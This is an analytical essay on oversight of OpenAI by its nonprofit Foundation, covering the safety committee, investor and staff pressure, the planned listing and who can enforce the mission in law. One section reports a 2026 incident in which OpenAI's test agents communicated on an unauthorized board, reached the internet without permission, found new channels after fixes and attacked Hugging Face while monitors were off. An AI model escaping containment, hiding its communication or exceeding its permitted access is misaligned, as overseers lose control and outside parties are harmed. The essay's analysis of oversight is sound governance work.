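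So far the Foundation has hired people to run its grantmaking. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. Observer lists Jacob Trefethen for life sciences, Wojciech Zaremba for AI resilience, Anna Makanju for civil society and philanthropy, Robert Kaiden as chief financial officer and Jeff Arnold as director of operations. None of these jobs involves overseeing the company. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that the Foundation had no executive director as of mid-2026, and Not For Private Gain found the post still empty in September.

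A later recruitment notice from the OpenAI Foundation describes the team as "still small" and advertises more than 20 openings, including heads of Alzheimer's disease work, grant operations and talent. It doesn't name every opening, so one could be to support the safety committee, but it describes the work as building the Foundation's programs and operations.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation similarly when he testified in Musk v. Altman. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't, called it a "grantmaking organization," and said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the Foundation as an overseer.

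Taylor's testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question was about research and a committee can oversee safety without running a laboratory. Still, Taylor described safety as the company's job without mentioning that a committee of the nonprofit can halt a release. Together with the hiring record, this suggests that the Foundation has put much more effort into its grants than into supervising OpenAI.

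The committee could rely on OpenAI's safety researchers instead of hiring its own staff. The researchers know the company's models better than any outsider could, and the committee can question them for free. But they work for the managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to check. Because they depend on those managers for pay and promotion, they may not tell the committee that a manager ignored their advice. They also can't easily check their own work.

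The Foundation could easily afford independent help. Forty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion the Foundation pledged in grants. They could read test results before managers summarized them, and work full time on questions that directors with other jobs might have a few hours a month to consider. Finding forty people with the right skills would be much harder than paying them, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

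### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the oversight arrangements because warning signs had appeared for weeks beforehand. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
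| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert led on-call staff to suspicious activity by agents, but they decided the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After agents crashed an internal service, the security team opened an incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
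| July 10–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently without OpenAI's staff noticing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack |
| July 19–20 | A new alert started an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |

One team had seen the message board in late May, and on-call staff had come across it in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the security flaws they knew about and let testing continue. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

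So the information did not get from one part of OpenAI to another. A committee of part-time directors is much further from the work than a neighboring team, and would have had little chance of learning about the board unless someone had the job of telling the committee. If OpenAI had told the SSC about every case of unauthorized internet access within two days, the committee would have had about six weeks' warning before the attack.

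Such a rule would also have produced many reports. One OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been "happening for a while." California's lawsuit of November 2026, which names the Foundation as a defendant, alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Few of these incidents were nearly as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Somebody would have had to sort the reports and recognize which incidents were related, and dedicated staff could do that for the committee.

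Independent staff might also have noticed that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the tests in question, as the company has acknowledged. A director who assumes the monitors are on has no particular reason to ask, but an analyst who checks the safeguards on every high-risk test would have a decent chance of finding the gap.

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In a letter reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley called the failure to take stronger action "reckless" and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its investigation. Hindsight is a poor excuse for failing to pass on the observation from May that agents had used the internet without permission. It does, however, make the pattern look clearer than it was to the people on call in June, who were running a test meant to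 make agents attack software.

What the SSC knew before the attack is not public. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, it wrote that the committee would oversee the review and that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effect on research. It later promised to discuss the completed review with the committee. These statements all concern what happened after the attack. InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026) noted in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of its approach to safety.

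If nobody told the committee about the warnings in May and June, the main problem was a lack of information, and better reporting rules and staff would help. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, the main problem was its judgment, and it needs different members or stricter standards. Perhaps most likely, it received a general briefing on how hard agents are to contain, without the details that would have alarmed it. The evidence that information traveled poorly inside the company makes a lack of information more plausible than a deliberate decision by the committee to accept the risk.

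### What changed after the attack

Besides pausing some training, the company quickly locked away the research model most responsible for the attack, tightened the isolation of its tests and used more computing power for monitoring. These measures should make another escape less likely, but only some of the later changes make it easier for the Foundation to find out if one happens.

Christiano's appointment in September gave the safety committee a second member with deep technical knowledge of AI safety. In the discussion of Christiano's statement, a commenter asked whether the board could employ safety researchers who worked for the nonprofit and not for the company. That would do more to keep the board informed than adding another expert director.

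In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The dismissals may have made it harder for the committee to hear from employees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information to the press and said their contacts with outside experts were part of their jobs.

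This account comes from three people with an obvious interest in the dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for its decision. Even if it did, some employees will say less if they can't tell which conversations about safety might get them fired, and the committee has few other ways to learn what managers haven't told it. The committee could reduce the damage by giving employees a confidential way to contact its members, with a promise of protection for those who use it.

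Outside assessors may also help. OpenAI began working with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

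Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo, for example, can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

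The assessors could give the safety committee a technical account of the company's work from people who don't report to its managers, which the committee has apparently lacked. But the assessors' agreements are with OpenAI, and they investigate subjects that the company has agreed to open to them. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The Foundation's own analysts could pursue a problem into any part of the company's work, and would still be there for the next model.

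## Pressure from investors, partners and employees

Overseers who know about a danger and want to act can still lose if the company can't run without the people who oppose them. This happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023. At the time, the nonprofit governed the whole business, its directors had clear legal authority over the chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors had no seats on the board. The directors fired Altman on a Friday, and he was back in his job the following Wednesday.

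### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority required four votes, so without Altman and Brockman, the other four directors all had to agree.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that on November 17 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president, and he quit the same day. According to Brockman, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew in advance. The board made her interim chief executive.

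By Saturday, press reports suggested that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because investors and employees were pressing for their return. On Sunday Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees.

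OpenAI announced a deal late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. The staff letter had asked for Bret Taylor as a director, and Taylor became chair. Two of the letter's lead signatories, Wojciech Zaremba and Anna Makanju, now run programs at the Foundation.

The directors gave up their seats that week without being outvoted, so a special class of stock like the one the Foundation now holds would not have kept them on the board.

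### Why the board gave way

The charity's small stake in the business explains why OpenAI's investors and employees fought, but not why they won. Fan and Nguyen write that investors in a typical startup take board seats and use them to influence who runs the company. OpenAI's investors had no seats, but they and the employees would have borne nearly all of the loss if the company had collapsed, since the charity's stake was reportedly about 2%. Even if the charity had owned everything, the staff could still have left for Microsoft, and the charity would have lost far more.

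Another explanation is that the board prepared badly, and testimony in Musk v. Altman supports it. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had considered concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. Former directors described a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight." Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman answered "I believe so" when asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy.

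OpenAI's board gave little explanation when it announced Sam Altman's removal in 2023. A board with a year to think could have lined up a successor, warned senior managers and given Microsoft its reasons. But a fuller explanation might not have been enough, since Mira Murati had her own complaints about Altman and hers was still the first name on the letter demanding his return.

OpenAI's dependence on its staff and on Microsoft seems the best explanation for why the board reinstated Sam Altman days after firing him in 2023. Most of the company's value lay in what its researchers knew, and it ran largely on Microsoft's computers. The threat by 700 employees to leave was credible because Microsoft offered to hire all of them, had the computers they needed, and already held a license to OpenAI's technology. Without that offer, they couldn't all have found similar work at once. The board could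 have kept its legal control of OpenAI, but the company might have been left with very little of its value. The board made a walkout more likely by explaining the firing poorly, which gave employees no reason to wait.

The 2023 crisis is a less direct guide to what would happen if the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halted a model, because the dispute was about a popular leader's honesty, and staff rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast in their letter. Delaying a model doesn't by itself force employees to choose between the board and their chief executive, though a delay long enough to endanger the company's next fundraising might well do so.

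### How the need for capital becomes leverage

An investor without a vote can attach a condition to money that the company needs by a certain date. The board can refuse, but then it has to find the money elsewhere.

The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have become debt if the company had not restructured. The investors could then have demanded repayment with interest instead of waiting for a return on their shares. If the charity had refused to restructure, it would have kept full control of a loss-making company that owed its investors billions of dollars. Some of the money OpenAI raised later also depended on the restructuring. The investors had no seats on the charity's board, but they were able to change the charity's powers because the board agreed to the change.

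Now that the restructuring is complete, investors want a stock market listing, one of the two events that would release the last $35 billion of Amazon's investment.

The pressure on the Foundation would depend on how long OpenAI can manage without new money. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, puts the company's balance sheet at more than $130 billion at the end of September. If that is mostly cash, it covers about three years at the $40 billion to $45 billion a year that OpenAI reportedly expects to use up, so delaying one model by three months would not bankrupt the company.

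OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If most of that is still unpaid, it averages nearly $190 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, while OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027. Investors and lenders will have to supply much of the difference.

Investors also became harder to persuade in the autumn of 2026. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that in September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered its goal to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and given investors more time to join, but still hadn't completed the round. Its earlier rounds had usually beaten their targets. A company short of offers is less able to turn down an investor who wants a say over safety delays.

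OpenAI also plans to borrow. Lenders get no vote, but loan contracts often require a borrower to keep its cash or earnings above a set level. A long safety halt could put the company in default on such a loan.

The weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, gives a rough idea of how investors might react to a delay. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a yearly projection from recent sales, was about $50 billion at the end of September and had not grown two months later, leaving it nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The gap is about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. Investors told the Journal that they had become more worried about OpenAI's finances. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that shares of chipmakers and cloud companies fell sharply on the news. Holding back a popular model for two months could reduce revenue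 by a similar amount. Investors would probably forgive a delay more easily, though, because customers may still buy the model when it comes out.

In December 2026 Brockman told staff in a memo that their "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue," a measure in which money counts for less the later it arrives. Delay lowers this measure even when it loses no customers. At a hypothetical discount rate of 20% a year, $10 billion of revenue that arrives six months late counts as only $9.1 billion. Brockman also told employees to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission." Because the revenue target has a number, employees will find it easier to tell when they have missed it than when they have given in to those pressures.

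### What Microsoft can still do

OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* sets out the terms that the two companies agreed in April 2026:

- Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The license is no longer exclusive, and it continues however advanced the technology becomes.
- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though they still launch first on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* mentions an exception for technical constraints.
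- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI any of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models.

Microsoft also remains one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so it loses from any delay that lowers OpenAI's value. Whether it also loses revenue depends on the cap on OpenAI's payments to it. If the payments would reach the cap well before 2030, a six-month delay only postpones them. Otherwise, Microsoft permanently loses some of the money, because the payments stop in 2030.

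The old contract tied some of Microsoft's rights, and OpenAI's payments, to the arrival of AGI. This gave OpenAI leverage, since reaching AGI could have ended both. The new contract removed that leverage.

If the events of 2023 happened again, a board that stood firm could now buy computing power from Amazon and others, so Microsoft could do less harm by withholding its own. But the board would need its staff as much as before. Employees who moved to Microsoft could probably keep working with OpenAI's existing models under the license, and Anthropic has since become another strong alternative for them.

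### The planned stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing. It said then that it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company," according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. He told Fortune that it was a bad moment to go public "given everything happening with safety" and that the company felt no pressure to do so, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. By December, OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

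Altman also said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He apparently expects the work to be harder with public shareholders, so it is odd to plan on having them within months. The postponement is weak evidence that safety outranks money at OpenAI, because waiting also made commercial sense. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* pointed out in June that Anthropic's growth looked stronger and that OpenAI risked a lower valuation if it listed then. Altman told staff that the cost of computing might be a reason to hurry.

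A stock market listing would not by itself remove the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N stock. Stock exchanges accept unequal voting rights, and the founders of Meta and Alphabet control those companies through shares with extra votes. The Foundation's right is most at risk just before a listing, when a company usually rewrites its certificate of incorporation to convert investors' preferred shares into common ones. But the Foundation can block a rewrite that gives those shares a vote on electing directors, so it keeps its right unless its own board gives it up.

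Bankers may well advise the board to give up the Foundation's special voting rights, or to accept a compromise. Large investors often ask for a "sunset," a date on which such rights expire. A seven-year sunset would leave the Foundation's control intact on the day of the listing but end it in 2034. Most of the people deciding for the Foundation are also directors of the company, which wants a good price for its shares.

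The contract behind the SSC's approval right should normally stay in force if OpenAI goes public, because selling shares doesn't change who signed it. But startups' agreements with their investors commonly end on the day of a listing, and this contract might contain a similar clause. OpenAI could also list a newly created parent company that never signed the contract.

The listing may also make the contract public. A company going public in the United States normally has to file its certificate of incorporation and its most important contracts, though it can black out some details. If OpenAI has to file the contract, outsiders could at last read the terms of the safety veto. That would be most useful while the Foundation can still refuse its consent to the listing documents.

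Public shareholders' main option would be to sell their shares. Even without a vote on who joins the board, they could also press for higher returns in ordinary business decisions, question managers about every missed forecast, and sue if the company misled them about its risks.

OpenAI's daily share price would make the financial cost of caution visible. On September 14, 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, chipmakers' shares fell because investors feared a slowdown, according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). A fall in OpenAI's own shares would reduce its employees' wealth and make raising money more expensive. The company's lawyers would also have to decide when to disclose that the SSC had delayed an important model. Disclosure could finally give the public a record of how the committee uses its veto, but each use would also bring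 a market reaction.

Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes Altman as saying he would be happy to tell investors that OpenAI had to make a decision "extremely against your financial interest right now" for humanity's sake. He may mean it, and OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in August. But a pause that short at a private company cost investors very little compared with what the decision he described would cost them.

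### When employees want to slow down

The pressure that brought Altman back could also favor safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard or even impossible to contain in some tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

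In November 2023 nearly the whole staff signed a letter that dismissed worries about speed. If a large part of the staff now took the other side, the Foundation could halt a model knowing that the engineers agreed, and a chief executive who defied the Foundation couldn't count on them to leave with him. Employees could also force a delay on their own by refusing to work on a release.

The Axios report doesn't show a movement anywhere near the size of the one in 2023, when about 96% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter. Two dozen anonymous sources in and around two companies can describe a debate, but they can't show how many colleagues would risk their jobs over it. Many employees also have money at stake. OpenAI planned an employee share sale in June 2026 at $687.69 a share, which made 10,000 shares worth almost $6.9 million. In 2023 employees' financial interests were mostly in line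 with their beliefs and loyalty, but an employee who wants a halt just before a listing has to act against those financial interests.

Individual employees can still have a large effect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade." Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) reports that within days Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down. The Hugging Face break-in had already changed the mood, so Coxon's resignation was probably more a trigger than a cause. According to IBTimes UK, members of Congress called for oversight of the laboratories after the Axios report, and one wanted to hear from the employees directly.

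The Foundation could make this kind of pressure more useful by finding out what employees think before a crisis. A confidential survey before each major release, with the results sent straight to the SSC, would show the committee whether a few employees were worried or hundreds were.

### What one company's halt achieves

Even a halt that survives all this pressure stops only OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI would finish a certain kind of dangerous system in January, Anthropic in April and Google in July. If OpenAI stops for a year, the first such system still arrives in April, only three months later than it would have without the halt.

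The halt does more good if the danger comes from a flaw in OpenAI's own model, because a rival's model may not share it. Stopping OpenAI's agents would have prevented their break-in at Hugging Face, whatever Anthropic or Google was doing. The three-month calculation applies to dangers that any sufficiently capable system would bring. For those dangers, halting alone might even do harm if customers and researchers moved to a less careful company.

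An agreement among the leading developers would solve much of this problem. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reported in September that Altman had suggested a coordinated plan might come soon. OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. But Altman also wrote that slowing down did not mean stopping, and in July he had warned that joint action must not look like collusion between laboratories, as OKdiario notes.

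The Foundation can't bind OpenAI's rivals, but its veto could help with a safety agreement among the companies. Each company would want assurance that the others wouldn't quietly break the agreement for money. A committee that could stop OpenAI's models, and had publicly done so, would provide some. The Safety and Security Committee is known to have requested delays twice, but the public knows almost nothing about those requests, so they give rivals little help in deciding whether to trust OpenAI.

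### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

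The second-placed developer would join the leader to prevent a final race in which nobody has time for safety work. With its closest rival no longer competing, the leader can slow down. This works best when two developers are well ahead of everyone else, because a third close behind would still force the leader to hurry.

OpenAI could argue indefinitely that the conditions aren't met. It would have to accept that a rival was careful enough to deserve help and was ahead, although Altman expects OpenAI to reach AGI very soon. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but two companies that are roughly level could each keep racing while waiting for the other to pull ahead.

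To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to stop training competing models and provide the rival with researchers, safety findings and perhaps computing power. It would still owe its suppliers for the computing it had ordered, and Microsoft would keep its license. Competition authorities would want to examine a deal in which one of the largest AI developers agreed to stop competing with another. Many employees would rather leave than work for the competitor they had spent years trying to beat.

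The SSC could stop OpenAI's models, but nothing in its publicly stated powers lets it order the company to help somebody else, so that decision would fall to the company's directors. There is a good argument that the mission-only rule would apply, since the promise exists to protect safety. If the directors refused, the Foundation could appoint directors who would keep the promise, but it would be asking them to give up most of the business that provides nearly all of the Foundation's wealth.

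## Who can enforce the mission in law

No one elects the Foundation's directors, so if they neglected the mission, someone would have to take them to court. The law lets very few people do that.

### Why the public cannot sue

American courts generally refuse to hear lawsuits from members of the public over a charity's mission, and leave enforcement to the state attorney general. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity. If any member of the public could sue, the Foundation might face a new case whenever somebody disliked a decision, and most of the people suing would have suffered no individual loss.

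The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce OpenAI's mission in law. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the state's Department of Justice. California's attorney general also supervises nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's does.

Directors can sometimes sue as well. California law lets a single director of a California charity sue over a breach of its charitable trust without a board vote. Delaware law is less clear on this. If it gave directors the same right, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could sue the rest of the Foundation's board. California's attorney general can also authorize a private person to sue in the state's name.

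Those who can't enforce the mission themselves can only ask the attorney general to act. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation called on California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI and move its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Bonta instead let OpenAI restructure on conditions, and the petitioners had no practical way to force a different decision.

An attorney general also has reasons to go easy on OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The first term of the California memorandum is about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Bonta was negotiating with a company that could threaten to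 leave, and the same document covered both jobs and safety.

### What the restructuring agreements add

Both attorneys general could already investigate a charity and sue it. The restructuring agreements mainly give them more information and earlier warning. The California Attorney General's memorandum contains these terms:

- **Meetings.** Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
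- **Notice.** The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- **Experts.** The attorney general can hire experts to review those transactions, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost.
- **Reports.** The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission.
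- **Disputes.** The Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute about the memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing.

The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts, so OpenAI can't use up the time by sending a vague notice. But the attorney general can't veto a transaction. To stop one, Bonta would have to negotiate with OpenAI or persuade a judge to block it, and three weeks is very little time for either. Delaware's review of the recapitalization took more than a year, even though the state hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help.

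The notice list is also shorter than the list of actions that need the Foundation's approval. If the company wanted to sell a valuable division to Microsoft without changing who controlled the rest, it would need the Foundation's approval, but the notice term wouldn't clearly apply. The right to paid experts covers only transactions on the notice list, so if the attorney general wants an expert to examine how OpenAI tests its models, the memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to pay.

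The memorandum's more basic weakness is that its only parties are the attorney general and the Foundation, although the company has to carry out many of the terms, including the annual report. If the company failed to publish a report, the attorney general would probably have to sue the Foundation, arguing that it could have made the company comply because it can replace the company's whole board. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would presumably order OpenAI to do what it had promised.

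Attorney General Bonta could also challenge the recapitalization if it turned out that OpenAI had hidden something important. He agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material, and he could argue that this condition had failed. Investors have since committed more than $100 billion to the new company, so I doubt a judge would undo the deal. The threat of a challenge is probably most useful in negotiations.

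A later attorney general could agree to end the memorandum altogether, and nothing in it requires a public hearing first.

### Broken promises and broken duties

OpenAI breaches the agreements if it fails to do something it promised, while the Foundation's directors breach their duties if they are disloyal to the mission or careless in pursuing it. The directors could breach those duties even if OpenAI kept every specific promise, for example by holding all the required meetings but never asking a difficult question.

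Some breaches are far easier to prove than others:

| Alleged breach | What the attorney general would need to show |
| --- | --- |
| The company published no annual report | That no report exists |
| The company changed its mission without notice | The amended certificate and the lack of a notice |
| The company refused the Foundation the staff it needed | A reasonable request and a refusal |
| The company's directors considered profit in a safety decision | What the directors had in mind |
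| The Foundation's directors failed to supervise safety | That they had no real system for learning about dangers, or knowingly ignored warnings |

Outsiders can't check many of the terms, even simple ones. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments and found public evidence that the company was fully meeting five. It "presumed" compliance with eight more, including the meetings with the attorney general, though nothing about those meetings is public. The attorney general can see much more, but the public has to trust that someone is reviewing it.

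Directors' duties are harder to enforce because courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on reasonable information. Claims that directors failed to supervise a company are even harder to win in Delaware. Courts there generally require bad faith, meaning that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or ignored warnings they knew about.

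Plaintiffs sometimes overcome this obstacle. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

OpenAI has a safety committee, which makes the same argument harder to make. A lawyer for the state could still argue that the committee was mostly a formality if it had no staff of its own and nobody was required to tell it when agents escaped from a test. The Foundation's directors couldn't easily blame the company for a lack of staff, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide what support the Foundation reasonably needs if the two organizations disagree.

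Such a case would depend on what the committee's members knew before the Hugging Face attack. If they had heard about the earlier escapes and done nothing, the state would have a plausible claim. If nobody had told them, they might escape liability, so long as they had made a genuine effort to stay informed. The law on directors' duties is therefore better at punishing deliberate neglect than at making a committee effective.

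### What the company's shareholders can do

Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations also lets shareholders sue directors who fail to balance the required interests, but only if the shareholders own enough shares, alone or together:

- In an unlisted company, they need at least 2% of the outstanding shares.
- In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

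At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 2% stake in OpenAI is worth $25 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own more than that. The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank very probably does too, since it completed a $41 billion investment in December 2025, according to The Conversation. Very few other shareholders own enough to sue alone.

A stock market listing would reduce the threshold from $25 billion to $2 million, or about 2,900 shares at the price of OpenAI's planned employee share sale in June 2026. Many current and former employees probably own that many, including some who left because they were worried about safety. Going public usually increases the pressure on a company to make money, but here it would also give thousands of small shareholders a right that only a few very large ones have now.

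Shareholders with the right to sue would still have little reason to use it. A shareholder who won would typically get a court order or money for the company, and might have to pay lawyers for years. If the order made the company more cautious, the shareholder's own shares could fall in value. The statute also protects a director who has no personal interest in a decision and is properly informed about it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision.

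Investors could even use the right against the mission, by suing directors for giving too much away. Shareholders' returns are one of the interests that directors must balance. If the company offered a medical model free of charge in poor countries, at a cost of $5 billion a year, a shareholder could claim that the directors had ignored the owners' interests. The claim would probably fail, but it might make the board more hesitant to approve similar plans.

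For safety decisions, the mission-only rule replaces the usual balancing. A shareholder who accused directors of breaking this rule would be enforcing a clause of the company's certificate, and could argue that the 2% threshold didn't apply. I don't know how a Delaware court would decide this.

The Foundation has the best reason to sue and more than enough shares to do so. But it can replace the company's directors more quickly than it can sue them, and it would be suing its own board members. People affected by OpenAI's models can't bring this kind of suit, since the statute gives them no claim against directors for poor balancing. If a model injures them, they can still sue the company under ordinary law.

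### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a donor to OpenAI, made the largest private attempt to enforce its mission. Donors normally can't sue over how a charity uses their money unless the gift came with enforceable conditions. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that Sam Altman and others had betrayed it by building a business for private gain.

Musk's complaint, first filed in 2024, made many claims, including false advertising and antitrust violations. It also named Bonta as a defendant, presumably because an attorney general has an interest in any case about charitable assets. By the trial in spring 2026, the only remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at another's expense.

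California's attorney general, Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Mathew, 2025) reports that his office wrote that it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest. The decision was reasonable, since Musk owned a competitor. But it shows how much enforcement depends on one office, because a charity's critics can rarely get to court without that office's support or a billionaire's money.

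After the two states allowed the recapitalization, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct." Herszenhorn and Ghaffary (2025) point out in *Musk's lawyer vows continued legal battle to unwind OpenAI restructuring* that Musk's suit could continue because the memorandum does not affect other litigation. OpenAI called the suit harassment.

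At the trial, David Schizer testified as an expert for Musk about the charity's control, including the bylaw on dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI could point to Kolter's testimony that the safety committee had delayed models. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline, so it never had to decide which side was right about control. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

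The ruling in Musk's case was about a deadline, so it leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity. It also has little bearing on the present structure, since Musk complained about promises from OpenAI's early years and the business that grew out of them. No court has yet decided whether the Foundation supervises the company properly, or what "safety and security" covers in the mission-only rule. If Musk wins on appeal and then wins a new trial, a judge could in principle order changes to the structure, but that would probably take years.

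The result of Musk's lawsuit doesn't prevent the attorneys general from bringing their own case, because they wouldn't be enforcing his rights. California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so a claim about the October 2025 recapitalization could come as late as 2035. However, Attorney General Bonta's agreement not to object would give OpenAI a strong defense if it had told him the truth.

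Musk lost, but his suit made OpenAI more accountable in one respect, by putting the bylaws, the directors' investments and sworn accounts of the safety committee's work into the public record. Outsiders learned most of what they know about how the Foundation uses its powers from this trial, and very little from the agreements meant to protect the public.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

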